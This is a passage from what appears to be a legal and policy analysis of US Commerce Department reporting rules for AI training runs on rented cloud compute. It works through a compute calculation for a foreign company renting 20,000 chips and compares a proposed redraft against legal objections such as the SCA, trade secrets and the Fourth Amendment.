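MIRI proposed levels of confidentiality for sensitive answers. Training methods and the location of model weights would have the highest level, and test results would be shared only with selected agencies. This would help reduce the risk of leaks, but it would not make it lawful to collect the information.

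The trade-off between legal safety and useful information is sharpest for foreign developers who rent computing power, because the developer reporting rule did not cover foreign companies. Commerce would have had to learn about their training runs from their cloud providers.

### One rental under two rules

Suppose a foreign company rents 20,000 chips for 150 days from an American provider. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 per cent of that, so together they perform 8 × 10^18 per second. A single training run would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days, and about 1.04 × 10^26 by the end of the contract. At full speed, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations over the 150 days.

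Under the cloud rule as proposed, the provider would first verify the identity of the company and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of it. It would then have to decide whether the rental "could result" in a model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, and would probably file a report to be safe. The report would be due 15 days after the transaction, when the customer would have completed at most a tenth of the run, so the provider would have to forecast the number of operations. It would also have to ask about the customer's security policies and past thefts, and might face follow-up questions with another 15-day deadline.

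A narrow redraft could combine several of the proposals. When the customer signed the contract, the provider would calculate once whether the chips, running at full speed, could reach 10^26 operations during its term. These chips would need 58 days, so a 50-day contract would be exempt, but this one would not. The provider would verify the company's identity and keep the records. The customer itself would notify Commerce, show the provider an automatic receipt before using the machines, and agree that the provider could confirm the total compute afterwards. A customer that planned to run a finished model would say so and have no further obligations.

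| Item reported | Main objections under the cloud rule | Treatment in the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment and contact details, IP addresses | SCA; European data protection law for individuals' details | Customer gives its name and a contact; provider keeps the rest |
| Number of operations | SCA; provider can only estimate it | Customer gives its plan; provider confirms the total with consent |
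| Start and completion dates | SCA; provider may know only the rental dates | Customer reports them |
| Chip model and other training practices | SCA; trade secrets, for practices beyond the chip model | Customer reports the chip model only |
| Policies protecting the weights | SCA; trade secrets; provider may not know them | Dropped |
| Past thefts of weights or code | SCA; trade secrets; provider may not know of them | Dropped |
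| Judgement that the model could aid cyberattacks, implied by filing | Vagueness; First Amendment; Fourth Amendment if the provider must open files | Replaced by the threshold |
| Answers to follow-up questions | SCA; Fourth Amendment, because no neutral review comes first | Customer answers, and can object before any penalty |

Commerce would still need authority to require a foreign customer's notice as a condition of the rental. IEEPA probably gives it that authority, but a new statute would make this certain. A court might also doubt that the customer's consent was voluntary. And if the provider did not measure how heavily the customer used the chips, it could confirm only the maximum of 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

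Chaudhry's registry might not fill the gap. At full speed the 20,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the level that defines a large cluster, so they would not count as one unless they belonged to a bigger installation. A model can pass the training threshold on a cluster well below the cluster threshold if the developer trains it for long enough.

Under the redraft, Commerce would learn that a named company had planned a training run of about 10^26 operations, on which chips and when, but not whether the model could find flaws in software. Commerce could add a question about the results of the customer's own hacking tests, so the provider would not have to judge the model itself. But a developer in France might then prefer to rent chips in Europe, or it could lie and say it had run no tests.
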